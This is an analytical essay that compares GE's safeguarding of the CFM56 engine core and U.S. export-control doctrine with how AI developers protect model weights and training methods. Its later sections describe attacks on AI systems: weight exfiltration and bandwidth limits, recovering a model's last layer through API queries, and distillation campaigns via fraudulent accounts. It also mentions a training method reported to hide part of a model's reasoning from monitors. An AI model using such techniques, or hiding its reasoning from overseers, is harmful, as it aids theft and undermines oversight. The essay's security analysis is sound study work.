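Finally, the room was in France, a friendly country whose government had agreed to protect what was inside. American officials had less confidence in Japan, which had no national system for protecting secrets and so could not sign reciprocal security agreements with the United States. The French government could have sent police into the room at any time, and GE's fitters could not have stopped them. But France would have gained only a few cores to study, while risking the supply of cores that Snecma needed to sell engines.

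## Owning an engine and knowing how to make one

If the French police had seized a few cores from the locked room, Snecma's engineers could have taken them apart and measured every piece. American experts who studied such cases in the mid-1970s thought taking a product apart would rarely teach anyone how to make it. The CFM56 depended on their being right, because GE kept its core from Snecma but sold it inside complete engines to airlines worldwide.

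### Know-how above products

The best-known statement of this view is the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. The Defense Department had asked this panel of advisers how to stop American technology from strengthening communist countries. Its four subcommittees, which studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, all concluded that the government should concentrate on controlling design and manufacturing know-how, and that everything else was secondary.

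The board used "know-how" to mean "the detail of how to do things". The crucial details were mostly in manufacturing for semiconductors, but in design and development for jet engines, because the underlying science was largely public. A company learns such details slowly and seldom reveals them by accident, but it can teach them to others.

A country that learns to design engines can build as many as it likes and improve on them, instead of using one it bought until it wears out. The board stressed that no government can take back know-how once it has been shared. This had been the best argument against GE's licence in 1973. The board also thought reverse engineering rarely revealed a maker's current methods. It therefore wanted officials to judge a product by what its owner could do with it, and to save most of their effort for deals in which one company teaches another.

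To help officials find those deals, the board ranked 17 ways of passing on technology. The ranking ran from arrangements in which the seller actively teaches the buyer down to those in which the seller does almost nothing. Engine deals from before and after the report fit it like this:

| Channel | Board's rating | Engine deal that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Licence with extensive teaching | High | Rolls-Royce licenses its Spey to China, 1975 |
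| Joint venture | High | GE and Snecma develop the CFM56, 1974 |
| Sale of products without maintenance and operating data | Low | China buys two CFM56s, 1983 |
| Trade exhibit | Low | Any engine on a stand at the Paris Air Show |

The rating for joint ventures looks awkward for GE, especially since one of its vice presidents, Fred MacFee, chaired the jet engine subcommittee. But the board warned that the name of an arrangement could mislead, and told officials to look at how much know-how it passed on. GE acted more like a seller than a partner when it came to the core, and the locked room put that part of the deal near the bottom of the board's ranking instead of near the top.

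In 1991 the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Commercial Aircraft and Jet Engines* reached much the same view. It divided the critical technology into design, materials and manufacturing processes, and argued that the most important know-how lies where the three overlap. In a turbine blade, for example, the cooling passages must suit what the foundry can cast, the casting method depends on the alloy, and the alloy limits how hot the blade can run. A competitor that learned one of these without the others would gain little. The subpanel recommended dropping national security controls on civil aircraft and their engines but keeping controls on manufacturing data.

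### Objections to the doctrine

Four of the five members of the Bucy report's jet engine subcommittee worked for engine makers, which stood to gain from freer exports of finished engines. But these members also knew best how hard an engine is to copy. And GE, which had started a joint venture two years earlier, had little to gain from a recommendation to control such ventures tightly.

A more serious problem is that know-how spreads anyway. The National Academies subpanel wrote that product sales, patents, publications and competing research quickly spread much of it through the industry. It also found that no single country could control more than a few of the critical technologies on its list. If Washington forbade GE to teach something, a buyer might learn it from Rolls-Royce. The Defense Science Board accepted that a technological lead is temporary and that export controls can only prolong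 it. GE's offer to delay the core's export was based on the same reasoning.

Products can also be dangerous in the hands of someone who doesn't know how to make them. An air force can put a civil engine on a military transport without knowing how to cast the blades. To deal with this, the board proposed controlling the few products with direct military uses. That is sensible, but it requires officials to judge products case by case, which the board wanted to reduce.

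### What a teardown shows

The 1991 subpanel accepted that engineers could measure an engine's parts and analyse the metal, but doubted that they could then produce an acceptable duplicate. Cutting a turbine blade open shows the shape of its cooling passages, and a laboratory can identify the alloy and the coating. It is much harder to tell how hot the mould was, how fast the foundry cooled the metal, or how it stopped the ceramic inserts that formed the passages from shifting. A copyist has to discover these things by trial and error, scrapping many blades in the process.

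Tolerances are also hard to work out from a finished engine. Suppose one dimension of a blade measures 50.02 mm. The drawing might allow anything from 49.90 to 50.10 mm, or only 50.01 to 50.03 mm. A copyist who measures many blades can learn how much the maker's parts vary, but not how much more they could vary before the engine failed. The copyist therefore has to guess, and may make the blades very expensive by setting the tolerance too tight or destroy the engine by setting it too loose.

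Some of the most useful knowledge about an engine comes from flying it, and even its designers lack that knowledge at first. *Jet Engine Development in China* (Collins and Erickson, 2011) gives the example of the F100, Pratt & Whitney's fighter engine of the 1970s. Its designers expected time at the highest temperatures to wear it out, and allowed for 1,765 full-throttle changes over its life. Pilots made more than five times as many, and the engine's life was more than 30% shorter than planned. A perfect copy of an early F100 would have included the same design mistake.

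Simple engines are easier to copy. The U.S. House Select Committee's *Manufacturing Processes* (1999), a chapter of the Cox report on China's acquisition of American technology, describes the J69, a small turbojet that powered American reconnaissance drones. Several of these drones came down over China during the Vietnam War. A Beijing institute set out to copy the engine in 1965, began ground tests in 1971, and eventually supplied the copy for an anti-ship missile. But a missile's engine has to work only once, for a matter of minutes. The case for relying on know-how to prevent copying is much stronger for an engine that must run very hot for thousands of hours.

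### Airlines and repair shops

The 1973 security agreement did not restrict airlines. An airline could open the core of its own engine, and eventually had to as parts wore out. In an overhaul, a shop takes the engine apart, inspects the parts, repairs or replaces the worn ones, and reassembles the engine. Aviation regulators require the manufacturer to give owners the instructions for this work.

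Dozens of independent shops now overhaul CFM56s, competing with GE's and Safran's own. Maintenance was already an international trade by the time of the National Academies study, which counted 220 aircraft maintenance centres outside the United States. About 40 of them could completely tear down and rebuild a system, compared with 15 centres in the United States. These figures cover aircraft as well as engines, but they show that many foreign mechanics were already looking inside American products.

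The need for overhaul makes it harder to separate a product from know-how. The Defense Science Board gave its low rating to products sold without maintenance data, but no airline would buy an engine it couldn't maintain. The board listed products sold with sophisticated maintenance information among the exports that needed the most control. It noted that jet engine sales often included such information, but was somewhat reassured that the information was usually out of date. The 1991 subpanel was more permissive and wanted to allow the free movement of information needed to run aircraft safely and efficiently.

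A maintenance manual includes some information that would help someone copy the engine, such as how much a blade may wear before the shop must reject it. It doesn't explain how to cast a new blade, because the shop can order one from the manufacturer. A mechanic can therefore become very good at recognising defective blades without learning how to make them.

How much a buyer learns from an engine also depends on what it already knows. In 2006 Pratt & Whitney announced that it would sell spare parts for the CFM56-3, the version that powers older 737s, and American regulators later approved some of them. Pratt & Whitney had been making turbine blades for decades, so it needed only some engines to measure and no help from GE. An ordinary airline could not have developed the parts this way.

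Collins and Erickson think overhauling engines may be the most valuable part of China's joint ventures with foreign engine companies, because Chinese engineers see how parts fail and can use this in their own designs. They mention a shop in Zhuhai that is a 50-50 joint venture between the German firm MTU and China Southern Airlines. They also cite a claim that a Chinese repair plant extended the operating life of Russia's AL-31F fighter engine from 900 hours to 1,500. If the claim is true, the plant had learned something about the engine that its makers didn't know or hadn't passed on.

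### The two engines China bought in 1983

Washington did impose conditions on one early buyer. In 1983 China bought two CFM56s, saying it might fit the type to its Tridents, British-built airliners of the 1960s. According to the U.S. House Select Committee, the Defense Department was worried because the engines shared a hot section with those of the F-16 fighter and the B-1B bomber. Under the licence, China would therefore receive no technical data and could not take the engines apart. If work on the Tridents had not begun within a year, the manufacturer had to buy the engines back. China also offered to do the work at a civil plant in Shanghai, where GE's staff could watch.

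China later reported that a fire had destroyed both engines. The committee thought it more likely that China had broken the terms and reverse-engineered part of the CFM56 to develop an engine for combat aircraft. The suspicion is plausible, since a fire would conveniently explain why nobody could inspect the engines or buy them back, but the committee did not claim to have proved it. The committee is also not always reliable on engines. It writes that the LM2500, a GE turbine used in ships, contains the hot section of the F404 fighter engine, but GE developed it from the much larger CF6.

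The Defense Science Board had warned against this kind of arrangement seven years earlier. It thought a buyer's promises about how it would use a product could not guarantee anything, and noted that China had been reluctant to accept any safeguards. It also pointed out that such arrangements usually rely on the seller to report violations, so a company has to accuse its own customer.

Conditions on where a buyer may use a product are easier to check for machinery than for technical data. In 1995 staff of the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas visited a factory in Nanchang to inspect machine tools the company had sold to China for use in Beijing. They found a large metal press in a new building with no door big enough for it to fit through, so the factory must have put up the walls around it. An inspection could not have shown in the same way that a set of turbine blade measurements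 had been moved.

### The WS-10

China may have used those CFM56s to help build the WS-10, or Taihang, a fighter engine in the same class as GE's F110. China wanted it to replace the Russian AL-31 in its fighters. Several accounts say that the WS-10's designers modelled its core on the CFM56's, but the accounts differ on when.

All-Aero's *Shenyang WS-10* (2025) dates the CFM56s' arrival to 1982 and the start of work on the WS-10 to 1987, after China had abandoned an earlier engine, the WS-6. In *The Chinese aircraft engine industry*, Fehrm (2016) writes that Deng Xiaoping launched the project in 1986, the year China could examine the CFM56. A forum post titled *OLD JANE'S ARTICLE ABOUT WS-10* puts the start almost ten years before 1989, earlier than both CFM56 dates.

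The best date for the purchase is 1983, because the House committee quotes the terms of the licence. The start date of the WS-10 is less certain and matters more. If Chinese engineers began work around 1980, they cannot have started their design from the CFM56, though the CFM56 could still have influenced it later. The 1980 date may refer only to preliminary studies.

According to the old Jane's article, the Chinese engineers identified three main problems in 1989: a seven-stage high-pressure compressor, a short combustor, and turbine blades cooled by a film of air. The CFM56's compressor has nine stages, so the Chinese engine was not a straight copy. But the CFM56 also has film-cooled blades, so if the article is right, China had possessed good examples for about six years and still counted making such blades among its main problems. However, a forum's copy of an old article is a weak source,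 and the article may have confused the WS-10 with a separate research engine.

In November 2010, reports appeared that China was producing the WS-10 in series for a Chinese version of the Russian Su-27 fighter. Seven months later, Collins and Erickson judged that on paper it matched the engines of the American F-15 and F-16. But its makers were struggling to keep quality consistent as production grew, and China still relied heavily on Russian engines. An engine has 400 to 500 blades, and making one good blade in a laboratory is very different from making thousands that are all alike. Chinese specialists said their industry was weak at casting turbine parts and at forging discs from metal powder, though Pratt & Whitney had been publishing papers on such discs in 1976.

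China's engine makers have since solved many of these problems. StrategyPage's *China Finally Masters Jet Engines* (2020) reports that by 2019 all new Chinese fighters were entering service with some version of the WS-10. Janes (2020) was more cautious, noting that pictures on state television suggested the engine had begun to appear on the J-10, a single-engined fighter. About 300 earlier J-10s had used Russian engines. In late 2022, Kadidal and Narayanan identified what looked like two WS-10s on a J-15, China's carrier-based fighter, at the factory (*China's J-15 naval jet appears with indigenous WS-10 engines*).

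The best recent assessment, *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development* (Narayanan, 2024), finds that the gap between Chinese and foreign military engines has begun to narrow but is still significant, mainly because of reliability, and that China still depends heavily on Russian engines. That dependence is consistent with the other reports, since the many older aircraft in the fleet still have their original engines. The WS-10 now works well enough to replace a Russian engine from the 1980s, roughly four decades after China acquired the CFM56.

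### Did the secret leak?

This can be read as a damaging leak. GE had kept the core from its own partner, yet nine years after the first engine ran, China could buy two complete engines. If the committee's suspicion is right, the licence forbade disassembly but did not prevent it. China then built a fighter engine to match the F110, a close relative of the CFM56. Even the Defense Science Board, which doubted the value of reverse engineering, conceded that engineers can learn from a finished product which approaches work and so avoid some dead ends. That could have saved China years of work, since it had just given up on the WS-6.

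However, China took about 27 years after buying the engines to put the WS-10 into series production, and nearly another decade to trust it in single-engined fighters. By then the United States had put two further generations of fighter engines into service. The Bucy report's aim was to preserve America's lead, and by that measure the sale did little visible harm. Narayanan also doubts that reverse engineering helped Chinese engine makers much, and attributes their recent gains to independent research and a national programme that became a priority in 2016.

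The disagreement is over how long the WS-10 would have taken without the CFM56, which nobody can know. The CFM56's effect is harder to judge because China had other sources of knowledge. It was also operating and repairing Russian engines, and in March 1991, according to the U.S. House Select Committee, GE reportedly hired a company in Shenyang, the city where the WS-10 comes from, to make CFM56 parts. One of the committee's sources said the company installed advanced manufacturing systems to meet American airworthiness standards. If the CFM56 did help China, China may have learned more from this contract than from the two engines.

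Owning the two engines seems to have saved China little time. It probably gave Chinese designers a good idea of what to aim for but left them to work out the materials and manufacturing themselves. But the long delay also reflects how weak China's engine industry was in the 1980s. The same engines would have been more useful to the Soviet Union, which already made powerful turbofans.

### The Spey and the Garrett engine

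China's licence to build the Rolls-Royce Spey shows what a buyer can do when it gets know-how as well as a product. In December 1975 Rolls-Royce agreed to let China make the military version of the Spey, which powered Britain's Phantom fighters. China received drawings, manufacturing methods and training as well as finished engines. The Bucy report, dated less than two months later, complains that "a recent incident" had shown jet engine makers to be as ready as other companies to share know-how with communist countries. The incident was almost certainly the Spey deal.

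A factory in Xi'an had built a few working Speys by about 1980. With full instructions and British help, China had engines on test in four or five years, far sooner than with the WS-10. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the licence, because the Spey was a proven 1960s design, whereas the WS-10 was more advanced and largely new.

China did not start series production of its Spey until the early 2000s. It had cut military spending, and the fighter-bomber that needed the engine was years late and at first flew with British-built ones. The Defense Science Board had said that even active teaching works only if the receiver has a clear and adequately funded goal, competent people, and an industry that can supply parts and equipment. China in 1980 lacked at least the money and the industry. Chinese engineers also learned from the licence how to make a Spey, but not necessarily why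 Rolls-Royce had designed it that way. They would have needed to know that to design a better engine.

The U.S. government allowed China to buy the Garrett TFE731, a small American turbofan for business jets, but withheld the know-how to make or fully maintain it. According to the U.S. House Select Committee, the manufacturer, Allied Signal, applied in 1989 to sell China four of the engines for the K-8, a military trainer that could also carry out light attacks. The Commerce Department approved the sale in 1990 on condition that no design or manufacturing data went with the engines. A second licence, for 15 more engines, also excluded the procedures for repairing the hot section.

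This policy nearly failed a few months later. In September 1991 new rules removed the licence requirement for many jet engines, but kept it for those with the most capable kind of digital control system. Allied Signal told the Commerce Department, in a one-page document, that its engine had a simpler system, and Commerce dropped the licence requirement for it. This allowed the company to negotiate an agreement to produce the engine jointly with China. The Defense Department found out only in July 1992, and the deal ended after a review by several agencies. The licence requirement had depended on the engine's control system, but the important question was whether the company would teach anyone to build the engine.

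### What Snecma learned

Snecma had a much better chance than China to learn about GE's core, since its engineers worked with GE's for decades. It later designed its own cores. Snecma developed the whole M88, which powers the French Rafale fighter. On the SaM146, the engine of Russia's Sukhoi Superjet airliner, it took the role GE had on the CFM56, supplying the core and integrating the engine. Its Russian partner, NPO Saturn, made the fan and the rest of the low-pressure system.

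The dates don't fit well with crediting the CFM56 for the M88. Snecma began work on the M88 in the late 1970s, only a few years after the first cores reached the locked room. A decade into the partnership, American assessors still found gaps in Snecma's core technology. The M88's core is also smaller than the CFM56's and runs hotter, so GE's design would have been a poor model for it. Lasserre's explanation, that Snecma's skills came mainly from French military programmes, is more convincing for the M88.

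The SaM146 is harder to judge. Snecma designed it in the 2000s, after GE had become much more open, and could draw on both the M88 and 30 years of work on the CFM56. By then Snecma knew how to get an airliner engine certified, make parts that last tens of thousands of hours, and support airlines around the world. It had learned much of this from the CFM56, which also brought in a lot of money to spend on research.

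The CFM56 probably made Snecma a far better engine company without teaching it how GE makes a core. Snecma's owner, Safran, later designed its own engine for business jets, the Silvercrest, including the core. In 2017 the aircraft maker Dassault gave up on the Silvercrest after long delays and new problems with its high-pressure compressor, and cancelled the jet that the engine was meant to power. Experienced engine makers have such trouble too, so one failure proves little. But GE had been making the CFM56's high-pressure compressor for more than 40 years, and Snecma evidently could not just apply what its partner knew.

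## What would count as the core of an AI model

An AI developer who wanted to protect a model as GE protected its core would need four things to be true:

1. The developer can separate the sensitive part of the product from what the customer uses. GE's core met the rest of the engine at only a few points.
2. Holding or using the product does not reveal the sensitive part. Airlines could open their CFM56s and still had no idea how to cast the blades.
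3. Someone the developer trusts can keep custody of the sensitive part. In France, GE's own fitters did this behind a locked door.
4. Any leak is slow compared with the pace at which the technology ages. China had its two CFM56s for decades before the WS-10 could replace Russian fighter engines.

If all four conditions hold, the developer can sell the model worldwide and lose little. How much customers can learn by using a model, and who can be trusted to look after it, depend mostly on how the developer sells it, so the evidence on those points comes later. Separation, copying and ageing depend more on what the developer is trying to protect. The main candidates are the weights, the training methods and the training data.

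### Weights, methods and data

The weights are usually treated as the core. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a 2024 interview by 80,000 Hours, the RAND security researcher explains that the weights combine all the computing power, data and better methods a developer has paid for. A thief who copies them gets the benefit of that spending. Estimates at the time put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, and costs have risen a great deal since.

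Weights are also easier than an engine core to separate from the customer's work. Snecma had to know the temperature of the gas leaving GE's turbine and where the bolts went. A bank that uses an AI model only needs to know how to send it text and read the reply. The closest counterpart to Snecma's half of the engine is the software the bank builds around the model, with instructions, links to its documents and tools for searching them. The bank can build this software without seeing the weights.

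A computer has to read the weights to produce each word, so encrypting the stored file does not protect the weights while the model is running. Protecting them then requires a chip that can shield them, as confidential computing tries to do.

Training methods are the AI industry's know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect these methods, includes anything from the basic design of a model to tricks for running it cheaply. One example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Customers don't need to know these methods to use a model, so a developer can sell one without passing them on.

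Data is a weaker candidate because much of the text used for training comes from the public web, where rivals can collect it too. The RAND study leaves raw data out of its definition of methods but includes skill in choosing and cleaning it. Rivals cannot easily collect the material that a developer pays experts to write, or its records of how people use its models. The usage records resemble what Pratt & Whitney learned when pilots began flying the F100, since a company gets them only by having a product in service.

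| | Weights | Methods | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest equivalent in engines | A finished engine | Design and manufacturing know-how | Raw materials and service records |
| Where it is | A large file on servers | Code, documents and people's heads | Large collections on servers |
| What a thief needs to use it | Computers to run the model | Computers, data and skilled staff to train one | Computers, methods and skilled staff to train one |
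| What the thief gets | This model | Better models in future | Better models in future |

### Copying an engine and copying a file

Weights work without showing how anyone made them, as a finished engine does. But they are as easy to copy as a drawing. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the developer stores each in one byte, which is eight bits. The file is then one terabyte, small enough for a drive that fits in a pocket. The time needed to send it over a network is:

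Copying time = size of the file in bits ÷ bits sent per second

At one gigabit (1 billion bits) per second, a speed many homes can now buy, transferring 8 trillion bits takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

A trillion weights is a realistic number. Leading American developers rarely publish the size of their models, but companies that release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually do. The investor Tunguz lists two such models from July 2026: Inkling, with 975 billion weights, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 2.8 trillion.

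A stolen CFM56 is a single engine of about two tonnes, and the thief has to find spare parts as it wears out. Stolen weights don't wear out, and the thief can run as many copies as there are computers to run them on. A single server with eight high-end AI chips has roughly enough memory for a trillion weights at one byte each. A stolen drawing of an engine part is also less useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs a foundry that can make the part.

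The size of the file does give the developer one defence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave its systems, so that anyone copying the weights would have to move them slowly or set off an alarm. The limit has to be very strict to make much difference:

| Speed available to the thief | 1 trillion weights | 2.8 trillion weights |
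|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 26 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 259 days |

At the lowest speed, copying even the smaller model would take three months, which is how long the developer has to notice the theft. But a thief inside the company could carry the file out on a drive, and one who had already broken in could shrink the file before copying it. Rounding each weight to half a byte would halve the copying time but make the model's answers somewhat worse.

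### What a thief could learn from the weights

To run a stolen model, a thief needs to know its architecture, meaning how many layers of calculation it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Stolen weights therefore reveal some of the developer's methods, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks they reveal little else. The thief would not learn which data the developer used and in what order, how fast it adjusted the weights at each stage, or which experiments failed. Similarly, a copyist who cuts open a turbine blade can see its structure but learns little else about how it was made.

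Banerjee mentions an exception. If the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might be able to learn the developer's secrets by asking the model. This would be like GE leaving the drawings inside the engine. The developer can easily avoid this, at least for models it sells.

A thief who can't build a successor from scratch can still retrain the stolen model. Retraining costs far less than the original training, and it could remove the model's refusals to help with weapons or make the model better at a particular job. In this respect weights can be called a core, because engine makers also save money by building derivative engines from an existing core.

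Unlike jet engines, AI models can help to develop other models. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from rather vague instructions. OpenAI's researchers also use Sol to fix training systems and run experiments. So although stolen weights do not contain the method for building the next model, a thief might be able to use the stolen model to help work it out.

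It is uncertain how much they would help. In 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect had several leading models try to improve a training process without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked best resembled ones already published. That would disappoint a company at the front of the field, but a thief trying to catch up could gain a lot from an assistant that applied known ideas well.

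### Methods as secrets

The Bucy report of 1976 ranked know-how above products, which implies that AI developers should guard their methods first. The RAND study similarly suggests that some methods are worth more than any single model. Weights can be used immediately, but a better training method improves every model its owner trains afterwards.

According to the study, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold improvement each year. If that pace still holds, a training run that costs $1 billion with this year's methods would have cost roughly $3 billion with last year's. A rival a year behind who stole all of this year's methods would save nearly $2 billion on a run of that size, while a thief who could afford only $1 million of computing would save less than $2 million. Stolen methods are therefore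 most useful to large rivals, whereas stolen weights are useful to anyone who can pay for a few servers.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated the improvement at about fourfold a year (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He also said some of the industry's secrets were worth $100 million and took up only a few lines of code. He was asking the government for help against industrial espionage, so he had a reason to choose a striking figure. But a secret that short would fit in an email, so limiting network traffic would not stop someone from sending it out.

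Leading developers try to keep their methods secret. By mid-2025 OpenAI had adopted what it called "information tenting", in which employees can see and discuss only the projects they have clearance for. People working on o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, could talk about it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, the company also installed fingerprint scanners in its offices.

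These rules did not stop a leak in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The method passes information through some of a model's layers several times instead of adding more layers. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, writes that it can save a lot of computing power but hides part of the model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company had limited its use of the method for that reason and would share more details later.

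The leak gave rivals two words and showed them that a leading developer had found the idea worth using. They still had to work out which layers to repeat, how often, and how to train the resulting model. Someone copying a finished engine gets the same kind of hint, but an engine maker might need years to build and run a new turbine to test it, while a software company can test an idea in days or weeks.

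Methods are harder to guard than weights because hundreds of researchers have to know them to do their daily work, while a developer can keep its weights on a few servers and off its employees' laptops. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, notes that people often move between AI companies and take secrets with them, and that dividing up information leaves fewer researchers to spot the solution to a problem. The RAND study's strictest level of protection, meant to stop the most capable governments, would ban remote work on the most sensitive methods, restrict travel and house some staff on site. The 20 experts who advised the study disagreed about whether such protection was worthwhile.

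GE could keep its know-how in Ohio and ship only finished cores. AI developers can make the same division, because they can sell a model without telling customers how they trained it. But the weights have to be on whatever computers answer the customer's questions. For a developer deciding how to sell, the weights therefore correspond to GE's core. The training methods correspond to the know-how that GE never shipped, and they need protection whether or not the developer sells anything.

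### How quickly stolen weights lose value

A stolen model is worth little to most buyers once they can download one that is just as good for nothing. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. Other measurements give a longer gap:

| Measurement | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|
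| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Analysis of 17 tests, public tests only | 4–6 months |
| Analysis of 17 tests, private tests only | 8–10 months |
| UK government institute, hacking and cyber defence, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking and cyber defence, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

*How far behind are open models?* gives the figures for 17 tests. Its longer estimate is probably closer to the truth for everyday work, because developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, but not for one they have never seen. The British figure is from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's later figure is from its *Open-weight models*. Together, these figures suggest that a stolen model would keep most of its commercial advantage for between four and ten months.

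Even during those months, the thief might struggle to make money. Most office work does not need the best model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), and in July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. Banerjee adds that a thief selling access to a stolen model would have to compete on price with the company that made it, which has far more computers.

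The fourth premise still fails, because although AI technology ages much faster than engine technology, copying has sped up far more. A model's useful life of four months is about 2,900 hours, and copying a trillion weights takes 2.2 hours, so the thief would still have more than 99.9% of that life left.

The short life of a model also makes the developer's job easier. GE had to keep its core secret for years, while a developer may need to guard each set of weights for only a year or so, though it then has to guard the next set just as well.

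All these estimates assume that other companies will keep giving away good models, but those companies may not be able to keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. If the open-weight companies fell further behind or stopped publishing their weights, a stolen model would stay valuable for longer.

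A model's commercial value is also a poor measure of its danger. A model that can break into computers doesn't lose that ability when a better one comes out. It becomes less dangerous only as people repair the flaws it can find, and a few months' head start on those repairs can matter a great deal. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the fixes. Someone who stole a better model could presumably do more.

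The most valuable weights to steal are probably those of a model that the developer has not released. The thief would be ahead of everything on the market, and no customer would yet have been able to use the model for defence. Banerjee imagines a government stealing a model that makes AI research five times faster (an illustrative figure) and using it to overtake the country that developed it. A government with that aim would not care whether it could sell access at a profit.

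Methods can stay useful for much longer than weights. According to the RAND study, some methods give an advantage for years, while others give one for only weeks because someone else soon finds the same idea. Nearly all leading language models still use some version of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, but hardly anyone would now want the weights of a model from that year.

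## Selling access while the developer keeps the weights

Most developers that keep their weights secret sell hosted access. The customer sends text over a network, the model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and the customer gets text back. If a bank's software asks a model to summarise a loan application, this is what happens:

1. The bank's software sends the application and some instructions over an encrypted connection to an entry point called an API (application programming interface). It includes a secret key that identifies the bank's account.
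2. The developer's servers check the key and the account's usage limits, and often screen the text for forbidden uses.
3. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
4. Chips that hold the weights score every token the model could write next, and the program picks likely ones until the summary is complete.
5. The servers send the summary back and charge the bank for the tokens it sent and received.

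When a developer sells access to a model, the weights never leave the servers. This is much stricter than the CFM56 deal, which kept the core from Snecma but let every airline that bought an engine own one. An AI customer has no copy of the weights to take apart, so the developer does not have to rely on the kind of conditions that came with China's two engines in 1983. If the developer stops trusting a customer, it can close the account, and the customer keeps only the text it has already received.

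### Whose computers

A developer can sell access to its model directly or through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Many large customers prefer the cloud company because it already stores their data and bills them. Even when a developer sells directly, the model often runs on another firm's computers. Anthropic, for example, has a computing deal with SpaceX.

When a developer runs its model on a cloud company's computers, the cloud company has custody of the weights. GE could keep Snecma's staff out of one room in France, but an AI developer can hardly lock a cloud company out of its own data centre. The developer can limit which employees may handle the weights, but encryption does not protect them while an ordinary chip is running the model.

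Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train their own models, so the company holding a developer's weights may be a competitor, as Snecma could have become. Like Snecma, it has reasons not to copy what it is trusted with. It earns money from hosting the model, and no other developer would trust it if it copied one developer's weights. The contracts governing who may handle the weights are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection they add.

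### Working out the weights from the answers

A customer can ask a hosted model as many questions as it can afford and study the answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this was enough to recover one layer of weights from models OpenAI was selling. It was the last layer, which turns the result of all the earlier calculations into a score for each token:

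Scores = W × internal result

The internal result is a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, and its length is called the model's width. W is a table of weights with one row for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so the model builds a very long list of scores from a much shorter list. If the width were two, the scores for any third question would be a mixture of the scores for the first two. In a real model this happens after a few thousand questions, and the number of questions it takes is the width. Standard algebra then recovers W, except that its columns are mixed together in an unknown way.

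The researchers recovered the whole layer from two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 in fees, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI, which had permitted the tests, confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of the larger models.

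The attack relied on two features of the API, one that showed customers the model's probabilities for the top few tokens and one that let them make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Restrictions like these also affect honest customers, some of whom used the features to keep a model's output in a fixed format.

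The last layer is only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model that Carlini and colleagues also tested, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights (about 262 million), or 0.4% of the total. They saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because those include steps that simple algebra cannot undo. According to *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), the limit is the information in the outputs, so a cleverer version of the same attack would not reach those layers either. Snecma was in a similar position with GE's core, since it could work out the temperature in the turbine but not how GE made the blades.

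### Copying the ability instead

A rival does not need the weights if it can train its own model to do the same things. In distillation, it sends many tasks to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the replies. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar replies. The rival can also use the teacher to grade the student's work or to write new training tasks.

A language model produces text, and developers train language models on text, so every answer a developer sells could help a competitor train its own model. Engines have no real equivalent, since the thrust from a CFM56 does not help an airline cast a turbine blade.

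Developers also routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that secretly distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it sent Congress a memo accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. Google reported a distillation campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

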